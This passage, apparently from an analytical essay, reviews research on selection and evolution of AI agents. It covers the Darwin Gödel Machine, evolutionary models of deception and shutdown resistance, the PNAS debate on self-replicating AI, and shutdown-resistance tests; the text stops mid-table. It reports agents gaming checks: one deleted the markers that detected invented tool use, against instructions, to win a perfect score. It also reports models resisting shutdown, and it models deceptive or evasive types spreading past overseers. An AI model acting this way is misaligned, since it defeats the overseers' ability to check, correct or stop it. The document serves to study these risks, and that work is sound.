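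where *α* is the share of test tasks it solved and *n* is the number of its children that could still edit code. A childless agent that solves 50% of the tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as a childless one that solves 20%. Once the better agent has ten working children, the weaker one is slightly more likely to be next.

OpenAI's o1 model then read the log of a task the parent had failed and described one general improvement. The parent wrote that improvement into a copy of its own code. The new agent attempted ten coding tasks, and more if it did well enough. Only 51.3% of new agents could still edit code. The system discarded the rest because they could neither solve tasks nor produce descendants.

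After the run had produced 80 new agents, the best one solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new code also improved results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model not used in the run. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

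A version that always chose the highest scorer as the parent reached only 39.7% on SWE-bench, perhaps because it dropped lines that would have improved later. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, and always choosing the top scorer might have ended that line at either point.

### An agent that removed the evidence

Zhang and colleagues monitored the agents and found no sign of harmful behavior. But these were coding tests, so they don't show how the agents would respond to a shutdown command.

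In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a problem with Claude, which sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result without running anything. They had the software add markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating tool use. One agent got a perfect score after only two rounds of changes in its ancestry because it had deleted the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. Claude could still invent results, but the software could no longer detect them. Another agent made real progress on the problem but scored lower, 1.67 out of 2.

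The score selected for logs that appeared free of invented results, and agents could easily produce such logs by deleting the markers. They cheated this way more often when they could see the checking code.

### Later systems

Humans wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's procedure for proposing improvements, and the agents couldn't change it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too. Agents added a lasting memory and ways to track their own performance. On a test of predicting which research papers a conference would accept, the median score rose from 0 to 0.71, partly because agents learned to answer in the required format. The main experiments kept the rule for choosing parents fixed. If agents could rewrite that rule as well, humans would no longer fully control which agents reproduce.

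*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run of a similar system, AIDE², which proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent and accepted seven. The agent's score on hidden data rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that human engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

Reward hacking also fell during selection. In a separate test, agents wrote code that was supposed to speed up the training of neural networks. In 55% of 38 cases, the original agent's code was faster in the measurement the agent could see but not in real use, compared with 32% for the final agent. The grade used for selection never measured this behavior, so the drop looks like a correlated response to selection for research ability. There are at least two other explanations. The grade came from data the agents couldn't see, so it penalized solutions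 that only looked good on visible data, which is close to selecting against reward hacking directly. The model that wrote the changes may also tend to add precautions, since the final agent's prompts include a reminder that hidden data will decide the score. A run that accepted rewrites at random would help to separate these explanations, as the neutral condition did in the arithmetic markets.

The final agent also contained a repair to one task's scoring script, which had been crashing whenever any test case failed. The repair was harmless, but an agent had changed part of the process that graded it.

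It is unclear whether better agents are also better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues had an evolved agent do the rewriting in three runs, which ended at an average grade of 0.780. Three runs with the human-engineered agent doing the rewriting ended at an average of 0.782. Three runs each are too few to show whether either agent is better at rewriting.

### Harris's tree of programs

Harris models a more extreme process, in which an AI can design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Biological mutations are mostly small and roughly reversible, so biologists can treat evolution as a population moving over a fixed landscape. Harris uses an infinite tree instead. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the programs it might design. No line of descent returns to an earlier program.

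Two quantities drive the process. Humans set the fitness *f*ₙ of program *n* through the computing resources they allocate to its descendants. They don't set the design probability *Q*ₘₙ, the chance that program *n*, when it designs a successor, produces program *m*, because they can refuse to run a design but can't determine what an AI will propose. If *y*ₙ(*t*) is the amount of program *n* in generation *t*, then

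*y*ₘ(*t* + 1) = Σₙ *Q*ₘₙ *f*ₙ *y*ₙ(*t*)

In words, each program gets resources according to its fitness and then divides them among the successors it designs.

Average fitness need not rise, even though humans give more resources to the programs they prefer. Suppose every program designs exactly one successor, which is half as fit as itself. Humans can only choose among the programs that exist, so fitness falls toward zero however carefully they choose. Even in biology, the fittest type doesn't always become the most common. If most of its offspring carry harmful mutations, a less fit type whose offspring resemble it more closely can displace it. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this.

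Long-run success in the model depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent. Let *Z*ₙ(*s*) be the total amount of program *n*'s descendants after *s* generations, starting from one unit of *n*. The lineage exponent is

*g*ₙ = lim *Z*ₙ(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* grows

or the lineage's average growth factor per generation over the very long run. (When the limit doesn't exist, Harris works with upper and lower versions of it.)

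For example, suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all of its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but all of its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. By the fourth, B's lineage is larger, at about 3.4 to A's 3. A's share then shrinks toward zero, because its lineage stays the same size while B's grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation.

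A self-preserving disposition could therefore help the system that has it and still disappear in later generations. If A got its high fitness by persuading people to keep it, but designed poor successors, B's lineage would outcompete A's.

A program's exponent is at least as high as that of any of its descendants, because their descendants are also its own. So exponents can fall along a line of descent but never rise, and lineages whose exponents have fallen below the original program's gradually lose their share of the population.

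Some engineers already select agents in this way. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that guides its search by a measure of whole lineages. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), this measure combines the performance of all of an agent's descendants. It can only include descendants that exist so far, whereas Harris's exponent depends on an unlimited future.

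### Why exact copying makes fitness converge

Harris proves that fitness rises to its highest reachable value under two conditions. The first is that fitness has an upper limit, *f*\*. The second, called *η*-locking, is that every program has at least a fixed chance *η* of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies.

The proof compares growth rates. For example, with *f*\* = 1, *η* = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.95, some reachable program has a fitness above the threshold, say 0.98, and its locked copies multiply by 0.98 in each generation. Programs at or below the threshold multiply by at most 0.95. Unlocked programs above it lose at least a tenth of their successors to locked copies, so the rest multiply by at most 0.9. Relative to both groups, the locked copies with fitness 0.98 grow by at least 3% per generation,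 so they and any other locked copies above the threshold eventually make up nearly the whole population. The same argument works for any threshold closer to 1.

Locking protects what a lineage has already achieved, so a run of bad designs can't destroy it. But with locking, almost all of the population eventually consists of programs that only copy themselves. If fitness has no upper limit, the result no longer holds, and a large share of programs with very low fitness can keep reappearing.

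Developers can copy a model's weights exactly, so something like locking is technically easy. The requirement that a copy keep its fitness forever is harder to meet, because people's needs change, and a model that gets a lot of computing time this year may get none in two years.

### When deception adds to fitness

The convergence result also explains why evolution in Harris's model maximizes the contributions of both capability and deception to fitness. A program passes on the two traits independently, so a deceptive AI is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. Under locking and bounded fitness, total fitness converges to its maximum, which is the sum of the two contributions' maxima, so each contribution must also converge to its own maximum.

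A simpler example, with only two types that always copy themselves exactly, shows how long this could take. The honest type has a capability of 0.9 and no deception, so its fitness is 0.9. The deceptive type is less capable, at 0.8, but deception adds 0.2, so its fitness is 1. It starts as 1% of the population. Its odds against the honest type begin at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 1/0.9 per generation, so it reaches half of the population after

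ln 99 / ln(1/0.9) ≈ 44 generations

| Generation | Deceptive share | Average fitness | Average capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.901 | 0.899 |
| 20 | 8% | 0.908 | 0.892 |
| 44 | 51% | 0.951 | 0.849 |
| 87 | 99% | 0.999 | 0.801 |

The systems improve throughout by the evaluators' measure, while their real capability declines. This doesn't contradict Harris's result, because here no deceptive system has the higher capability. If systems inherited capability and deception independently, a type with a capability of 0.9 and the full benefit of deception would eventually appear. It would have a fitness of 1.1 and displace both existing types.

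If developers produce four generations a year, 44 generations take 11 years. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in eight days, and at that pace 44 generations take about seven weeks. Chance also matters when few programs are deceptive. If each program's number of successors varies randomly, following a Poisson distribution, a single deceptive program with this advantage has about a one-in-five chance of founding a lasting lineage.

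### Shutdown resistance in place of deception

Harris's model assumes that deception raises fitness, which is reasonable because a system can directly gain resources by fooling the people who allocate them. The same can't be assumed of shutdown resistance. Under the theorem, selection maximizes a trait's *contribution to fitness*, not the trait itself. If people give fewer resources to systems that resist shutdown, the same mathematics implies that resistance will decline. Suppose 99% of systems resist and have a fitness of 0.8, while the rest have a fitness of 0.9. The resistant share then falls to 50% in about 39 generations. If resistance has no effect on resources, the theorem makes no prediction about it.

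The result on deception therefore applies to resistance only if resistance increases the resources that people allocate. It could when an agent finishes more work by ignoring requests to stop. In the earlier market example, an agent that was interrupted in 5% of its tasks and always stopped earned 57 units per task, while one that never stopped earned 60. If people allocated resources in proportion to earnings, a resistant type that started at 1% of the population would need about 90 generations to reach half. Resistance could also attract resources by making users dependent on a system, as Hendrycks suggests, but only if their dependence leads people to fund the system's descendants.

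Resistance could also spread without selection, because humans don't control the design probabilities. Suppose resistant and non-resistant systems have the same fitness. If non-resistant systems design a resistant successor 1% of the time, and resistant systems design a non-resistant one 20% of the time, the resistant share settles at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.20), or about 5%. If resistant systems instead take care to pass the disposition on and fail only 1% of the time, the share settles at 50%.

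That rise would belong entirely to the transmission term of the Price equation. A system that aims to preserve its motivation has a reason to design successors this way, and a developer who checks only whether resistant systems get more resources would find nothing wrong. This possibility seems more serious than selection for resistance, at least while developers dislike resistance and can detect it. To prevent it, humans would have to inspect what AI systems build into their successors, as well as measure how well the successors perform.

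### Selection compared with inherited learning

Selection is slow because a rare type has to displace a common one. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much faster a population changes when its members can pass on what they learn.

In one model of evolution, each generation faces one of two environments, and each individual bets on one of them. Only those who bet correctly reproduce. If the first environment occurs 60% of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 60% of its members bet on it. A lineage whose members all make the same bet dies out the first time that bet is wrong.

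The first environment's probability then changes permanently from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best behavior, and the rest have the old one. Lo and Zhao compare three ways of adapting:

- In Darwinian change, behavior is fixed, and the better-adapted lineage gradually takes over.
- In Lamarckian change, the other lineage also learns. It closes a fixed share of the gap to the best behavior in each generation, here 10%, and its offspring inherit the result.
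- In agent-directed change, the other lineage first tries out one or more variants of its behavior, each of which closes a random share of the gap, here up to half. It keeps the best variant and then learns as before.

| Kind of change | Generations until only 1% of the lost growth remains |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant per generation | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

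The adapted lineage's advantage is about 8% per generation, so it takes about 114 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half of the population. Learning avoids this delay because the common lineage can change without being replaced by a rare one. But if learning closed less than about 7.8% of the gap per generation, Darwinian change would be faster in the long run.

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² are closest to agent-directed change, but the figures from Lo and Zhao's model are probably too optimistic for these systems because every variant in the model is an improvement. About half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's new agents couldn't edit code, and AIDE² rejected 92 of its 99 proposals.

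The 90 generations calculated above are therefore not a safe lower limit for shutdown resistance. If resisting interruptions improved the score that guides an agent's search, a whole lineage could become more resistant within a few generations, without a rare resistant type having to spread.

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The learning lineage then converges on that target, and trying more variants only speeds this up. Selection can still correct the population, because lineages with the right behavior grow faster, but the correction is slow when the error is small. If the right behavior is 60% and the evaluator's target is 58%, the lineage at 60% needs more than 10,000 generations to reach half of the population. If no lineage starts with the right behavior, selection can't make this correction. In AI development, people allocate the resources, so real success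 can correct a mistaken score only if somebody notices the mistake.

### Would automatic scoring help?

Harris proposes replacing human judgment with automatic scoring. This would remove the advantage of deceiving human evaluators but, as Harris acknowledges, wouldn't stop reward hacking.

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how limited that protection can be. An agent got a perfect score by disabling the fully automatic detector for invented tool use. It did not have to fool anyone during the run, but the result was much the same as successful deception, because an agent that still had the fault received a high score. Zhang and colleagues discovered this by examining what the agent had changed.

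Results from AIDE² are more encouraging. Its agents worked with one set of scores, and the system chose among them using hidden data. Reward hacking fell, and performance improved on benchmarks not used for selection. The most important factor seems to be whether agents can see or alter the score, rather than whether a human or a program produces it. The task also matters. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that models can train themselves successfully on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, but do worse on others. Models that grade their own work tend to exploit the grader.

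Automatic scoring could favor shutdown resistance more than human review does. A program that counts finished tasks gives full credit to an agent that ignored an instruction to stop, whereas a person reading the log might object. In the example with 5% interruptions, reviewers would cancel the advantage of never stopping if they cut resistant agents' resources by an average of 5%. Replacing those reviewers with a task count would restore that advantage. Adding shutdown tests to the automatic score would bring back the problem of agents recognizing tests.

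### What Harris's model leaves out

Harris lists several omissions. The AI systems don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to one another's strategies. They don't adjust their designs to what humans do, and humans don't adjust to them. Letting the AI systems adjust would probably favor hidden resistance, since a system that learned what its developers reject could design successors that hide it. Letting humans adjust would work against hidden resistance if they noticed it.

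The tree also allows each program only one parent, so it can't represent merging two codebases or reusing parts of an old system. Real models often draw on several earlier ones, so a disposition could enter a lineage from outside. Lineage exponents would then be harder to define, because a model's success could no longer be attributed to a single line of descent.

The model tracks shares of a very large population, which can make rare failures look unimportant. Harris shows that if usefulness depends on fitness in a smooth and bounded way, average usefulness converges along with fitness. But if a single badly misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, the shrinking share of such systems would be little reassurance.

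Finally, Harris assumes that humans keep deciding who gets computing resources. In the model, deception and resistance can help a system only by changing what people choose to fund. A system that could obtain its own computing power would not need their approval.

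## AI systems that reproduce without human control

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), considers what selection would favor if AI systems could copy themselves without people's approval. Evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry wrote it with AI researcher Steels. In what they call breeder scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control copying, as AI developers do now. In ecosystem scenarios, success depends on whatever the environment rewards, and human control erodes.

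Researchers have long evolved computer programs in two ways. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), engineers mostly write a fitness function, an automatic criterion for choosing programs. Other researchers set no goal and let programs compete as organisms do in nature.

### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a well-known system of the second kind. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes it as a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one 80-instruction program that only copied itself. The copies competed for memory and processor time. Once the memory was 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors. Copying flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly 3% to 8% of new copies differed from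 their parent.

Parasites typically began to appear within the first few million instructions of a run, and a single changed bit could produce one. The original program marked the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. A mutation that turned the first pattern into the second made a program measure itself as 45 instructions long. Its offspring therefore lacked the copying routine, but they could still reproduce by running a neighbor's. They outcompeted the neighbor without damaging it directly.

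Some hosts then evolved resistance, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, took the parasites' processor time and drove them extinct. Their descendants included programs that could reproduce only in groups, and cheaters later invaded those groups.

Tierra is good evidence that exploitation can evolve in programs far too simple to plan it. It is weaker evidence about self-preservation, because the parasites spread by using their neighbors' code to copy themselves, not by avoiding deletion. When the memory first filled up, most programs reproduced only once before the reaper deleted them.

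Ray also designed Tierra's instructions so that randomly altered programs would often still work. In ordinary machine code, almost any random change breaks a program. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, points out that AI systems that improve their own code by design might not face this obstacle. Ray kept his programs inside a simulated computer partly because programs that evolved on real machines could be hard to eradicate.

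### Why failed eradication favors evasion

Müller and colleagues expect attempts to control evolving AI to favor systems that evade control, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Weeding by hand has a similar effect, because the plants that farmers fail to recognize as weeds survive and reproduce. *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* gives the example of false flax, which came to resemble cultivated flax in appearance, seed size and time to maturity. Some barnyard grass mimics rice in the same way.

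Suppose 100 of the 10,000 copies of a self-replicating program are unusually hard to find. Each sweep deletes 90% of the ordinary copies but only 50% of the evasive ones, and the survivors then multiply tenfold.

| Sweeps so far | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Evasive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 | 9,900 | 500 | 5% |
| 2 | 9,900 | 2,500 | 20% |
| 3 | 9,900 | 12,500 | 56% |

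Selection occurs because each sweep removes 90% of the other copies but only 50% of the evasive ones. If a sweep removed 90% of both types, the evasive share would stay at 1%. Sweeps that miss some copies can also succeed if copying is slow. If the number of survivors grew by only half between sweeps, the number of evasive copies would fall by a quarter each cycle, and both types would eventually die out.

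Programs that reproduce need not evolve resistance to shutdown. False flax, a weed, survived by looking like a crop farmers wanted. A program could survive by hiding, by copying itself faster, or by being so harmless that nobody bothers to delete it.

### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry and Friederich had already agreed that AI evolving without supervision would be dangerous, so the dispute is mostly about whether AI development is heading that way. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step in that direction. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that people still choose the system's benchmarks. He also quotes and answers Müller and colleagues' objections to his comparison with domestication.

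The first objection is that nobody centrally controls the copying of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread, so Müller and colleagues think the result looks more like ecology than domestic breeding. Boudry answers that it still counts as breeding when many people do the selecting. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the separate and often unconscious choices of thousands of people, and varied preferences should make it less likely that all AI evolves toward one selfish type.

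Boudry is right that many human choices don't amount to blind selection. But while a laboratory can discard a checkpoint so that no later models descend from it, an open-weight variant that 99% of users reject can still spread among the other 1%. Müller and colleagues warn that some of these users will want models with offensive abilities or the ability to evade filters. Boudry classes this as breeding by bad actors, which seems correct, but the models they breed could later escape their control.

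Having domesticated ancestors might not make AI systems that reproduce without human control safer. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them. Weedy rice is less reassuring. According to *Genomic revolution of US weedy rice*, it descends from cultivated rice and has evolved independently several times. One plant per square meter can reduce the harvest by more than 200 kilograms per hectare, and herbicides work poorly against it because it is so similar to the crop.

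The second objection, from Müller and colleagues, is that AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help a system escape human control, while breeders selected for traits such as milk yield and fruit size, which don't. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. He thinks a drive for self-preservation has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

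Chess is a poor comparison, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that runs commands can interfere with the software that controls it. Boudry's two routes also leave out reasoning about an unfinished task and imitation of human writing. However, he is right to separate ability from disposition, because selection for capability could make AI better at evading control without making it more inclined to do so. Neither breeders nor AI developers have ignored controllability, since breeders also selected for tameness and developers train models to follow instructions.

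Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that models already deceive well enough to undermine people's ability to choose safe ones. Boudry attributes most of this deception to models continuing a story as a human author might. For deception to evolve, he says, deceptive models would have to leave more successors than honest ones, yet laboratories retrain models they catch deceiving. In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that the origin of deception matters little, because deception that comes from training still gives AI leverage over people, which could help it acquire the ability to replicate with heritable variation.

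Boudry then argued in *What Does AI Want?* that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because deception doesn't affect whether the model propagates. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier point. If laboratories retrain the models they catch deceiving people, a model whose deception they miss is more likely to pass it on. Boudry's doubts about the later steps are more convincing, since the July reply doesn't show how AI systems with leverage over people would become a self-sustaining population.

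The reply also argues that people will have to judge complex AI by its behavior alone, which makes rare failures harder to find. For example, 3,000 independent tests have a 97% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses. Boudry accepts that this carries some risk but returns to his comparison with breeders who knew nothing about DNA. The stakes are higher with AI because the same rare failure could occur in many copies of a model at once, whereas a failure in one dog harms few people.

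Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that stricter regulation could have constrained known routes to a pandemic in advance. They added that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorization, though not as a result of evolution.

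Copying alone doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions, and a population lasts only if it replaces its losses. If each copy leaves an average of 0.9 lasting copies before someone deletes it, an outbreak that starts with 10 copies will produce about 100 in total and then end. At an average of 1.1, it can keep growing. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the April paper describes open-ended self-improvement as still confined to sandboxes. This supports Boudry's view of the present more than his confidence about the future.

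The two sides disagree less about what to do. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

### Rana and Singh's thresholds

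A ban or any other control requires a way to tell which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, propose assessing whether a system contains a working evolutionary loop. They list five properties:

- It can create new instances on its own.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or policies persist in a form that later instances inherit.
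- It has ways to vary them, for example by rewriting or fine-tuning.
- Rewards, market success, evasion or something else selects among the variants.
- It has access to outside resources, such as web browsers or cloud computing.

They would require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each agent's lineage, make variants revocable and run shutdown tests specified in advance. They would also bar agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves without supervision.

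These are mostly yes-or-no conditions, although Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds. An ordinary coding agent with a lasting memory and internet access may already meet several of them. It would be useful to add the average number of lasting copies each copy makes, which indicates whether a population could sustain itself. Lineage records would be valuable even if no AI ever escaped, because they could settle questions such as whether GPT-6.2 Astra descends from GPT-6.1 Astra.

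### When selection favors helping people

Boudry expects any escaped AI to end up in an arms race with its human and AI opponents, and he points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. That is reassuring only if the AI needs its hosts. An AI that doesn't need them could do harm without intending to, as in the April paper's example of cyanobacteria, which made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms by releasing oxygen.

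*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a model in which the degree of dependence can vary. An instance is a fixed amount of computing power running an AI. An aligned instance devotes a fraction *c* of its resources to a service to humans, while a self-directed instance devotes all of its resources to replicating itself. "Aligned" describes only this behavior, so an aligned instance could still resist shutdown.

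Aligned instances gain an advantage from helping humanity only if people favor the instances that helped. If their work makes people richer and people then fund all AI equally, self-directed competitors gain just as much without doing that work.

In the model, people reward an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. So *s* measures how accurately they target rewards, from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). A reward adds a fraction *B* to an instance's normal number of successors. If an unrewarded self-directed instance leaves one successor, the averages are

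aligned: 1 − *c* + *sB*

self-directed: 1 + (1 − *s*)*B*

Subtracting the second from the first gives (2*s* − 1)*B* − *c*. Lo and Zhao write *r* for 2*s* − 1, so aligned instances do at least as well when

*rB* ≥ *c*

With *c* = 0.1 and *B* = 0.25, *r* must reach 0.4, which means that *s* must reach 0.7.

| Chance of rewarding an aligned instance (*s*) | *r* | Successors if aligned | Successors if self-directed |
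|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.025 | 1.125 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.050 | 1.100 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.075 | 1.075 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 1.025 |

Larger rewards don't help if people hand them out at random. If *B* is below 0.1, even perfectly targeted rewards can't offset the loss in normal times.

Selection can still favor some alignment in that case because of shocks, which are failures that hit every instance of a lineage at once, such as a fault in shared weights, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown. People then restore some instances, with the same probabilities *s* and 1 − *s*. Suppose they give no other rewards and target perfectly, so that they restore each aligned instance to one successor and restore no others. Suppose also that each lineage starts with 100 instances, that *c* is again 0.1, and that a shock occurs in one generation out of 20. After 20 generations, a lineage with no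 aligned instances has disappeared, one with only aligned instances has shrunk to about 14, and one that is half aligned has shrunk to about 19. The half-aligned lineage does best because it shrinks more slowly than the fully aligned one in normal generations and still has aligned instances for people to restore after the shock.

More generally, if people only restore instances and never reward them in normal times, selection favors an aligned share of

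*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)*h*/*r*

where *p* is the probability of a shock and *h* is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people can do for it. Results below 0 count as 0 and those above 1 as 1. With *p* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.1, perfect targeting and no self-restoration give the 50% in the example. The share falls to zero if *s* drops below about 0.74. Even with perfect targeting, it reaches zero once *h* is about 0.53.

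Lo and Zhao also let lineages invest in self-restoration, the closest thing in the model to a self-preserving trait because it lets a lineage recover from a shutdown without human help. If *s* is 0.95, each unit of resources used to help people yields nine times the restoration that people give a single instance. Once a unit put into self-restoration yields more than that, selection eliminates alignment completely. The lineage uses about 4.5% of its resources to survive shocks both just before and just after this change, but after it, none of that investment benefits people.

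The argument from shocks depends on instances of a lineage acting independently, so that some help while others don't. This is doubtful because copies of one model may well behave alike. Lo and Zhao also analyze the opposite extreme, in which all instances of a lineage make the same choice. With the numbers above and perfect targeting, alignment then survives only if *h* is below about 0.16, instead of 0.53.

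Partial alignment may also be too little for people to survive, because the model assumes that AI systems' self-directed activity harms people. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of illustrative values with no self-restoration and no rewards in normal times, and selection favored enough alignment for human survival in only 2.4% of them. When they set the normal reward, *B*, to 0.2, this rose to 36.4%. The results suggest that rewards in normal times are a much stronger incentive for alignment than help after rare failures, though the percentages aren't probabilities of real outcomes.

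### Penalties and the cost of evasion

Lo and Zhao also study direct control, in which people reduce the copying of instances they judge to be self-directed. In their example, these judgments are wrong 10% of the time. An instance loses 10% of its successors if it really complies, 15% if it fakes compliance, and 20% if it escapes to places where people can't restrict copying. The table shows relative growth, where 1 means growth without any losses or penalties.

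| Reduction in copying | Self-directed | Compliant | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

A weak penalty favors self-direction, while a severe one favors faking because people sometimes punish compliant instances by mistake. Penalties between about 12% and 56% favor real compliance. Müller and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they argue that any control that isn't completely effective will select for ways around it. Evasion also takes effort, which the example of the sweeps left out. But if faking came to take less effort than helping, as it might well for more capable AI, no penalty in this model would favor real compliance.

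Alignment that people establish through control can also disappear after they lose that control. If aligned instances reproduce 5% less than self-directed ones in each AI generation, shocks are rare and people don't target their help, the size of a fully aligned lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8% of its starting value in 50 generations.

Lo and Zhao agree with Müller and colleagues that selection favors the systems that copy themselves most successfully, whatever anyone intended, and that AI able to sustain itself could be very dangerous to people. They disagree about whether selection outside central control tends to produce selfish behavior, because only Lo and Zhao assume that AI still depends on people. In the ecosystems that Müller and colleagues describe, a program can gain by taking resources from others, as Tierra's parasites did. In Lo and Zhao's model, people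 still supply rewards and repairs, and can tell with some accuracy which instances have helped them. If people lose that accuracy, or if AI no longer needs their help, selection in this model also favors instances that put all their resources into copying themselves.

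## Shutdown tests on successive models

The simplest way to check whether shutdown resistance is becoming more common is to give the same test to each new model from the same developer. Few published results allow that comparison, because researchers tend to test many developers' models at once and then write a better test for the next set of models. The available results show no consistent trend, and the largest apparent changes occur where the test also changed.

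The first comparisons used questionnaires, so they measured only what models said. In 2023, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown, according to Davaripour's *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026).

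Recent Claude models seem to have moved the other way. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Fiora Starlight, 2026), an essay written for the research lab Anima Labs, reports that newer models express much less aversion to their own retirement than older ones. Starlight suggests this may not be good news, because the models may have adapted psychologically to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. A simpler explanation may be that training changed how the models talk about retirement, which needn't change what they do when someone tries to shut them down.

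### Thirteen models with unfinished work

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish tested models' actions instead of their opinions in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026). According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, the model received a message saying that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

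Resistance to shutdown depended heavily on the instructions given. An instruction to comply with shutdown almost eliminated resistance in the two OpenAI models but left it at 72% in Grok 4. Adding that the model should comply even if this interrupted its task lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67%. An instruction that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction" lowered it to 2%.

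In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that these results are weak evidence that models would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, because the task involved no serious harm and one study of one task can't support broad conclusions. He also thinks the problem lies mostly with Grok 4, and that one could read most of the results for the other twelve models as evidence against widespread resistance.

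The point about harm is fair. The count of models is less reassuring about trends, because the three that resisted most were also the most capable in the sample. If that pattern held, more models would resist as other developers caught up. But three models from two companies are too few to establish the pattern, and two of the three almost always shut down once they were instructed to.

Thorstad's best evidence comes from a follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. When the team explained to three leading models how to shut themselves down, which only required going on to the next problem, resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models that they were being shut down so they could be wiped and replaced with a more capable model. A model disposed to avoid replacement should have resisted more after hearing this. The result fits much better with the models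 having misunderstood which instruction took priority.

### Stop requests in ordinary work

The objection about relying on a single task has been somewhat weaker since October 2026, when Biyani and colleagues published ShutdownMod, the test that inserts a stop request into a recording of an agent's work. They used 50 recordings from each of three sources: SWE-bench (real software problems), Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). They tested seven models with six versions of the request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

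In these tests, the model could check the operator's signature. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without that check on the first two sources. The table shows the percentage of tests in which each model failed to comply.

| Model | SWE-bench, with / without signature check | Terminal-Bench, with / without signature check | SWE-chat, with signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 / 8.7 | 11.7 / 47.5 | 6.1 |
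| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 / 16.0 | 8.5 / 6.7 | 1.7 |
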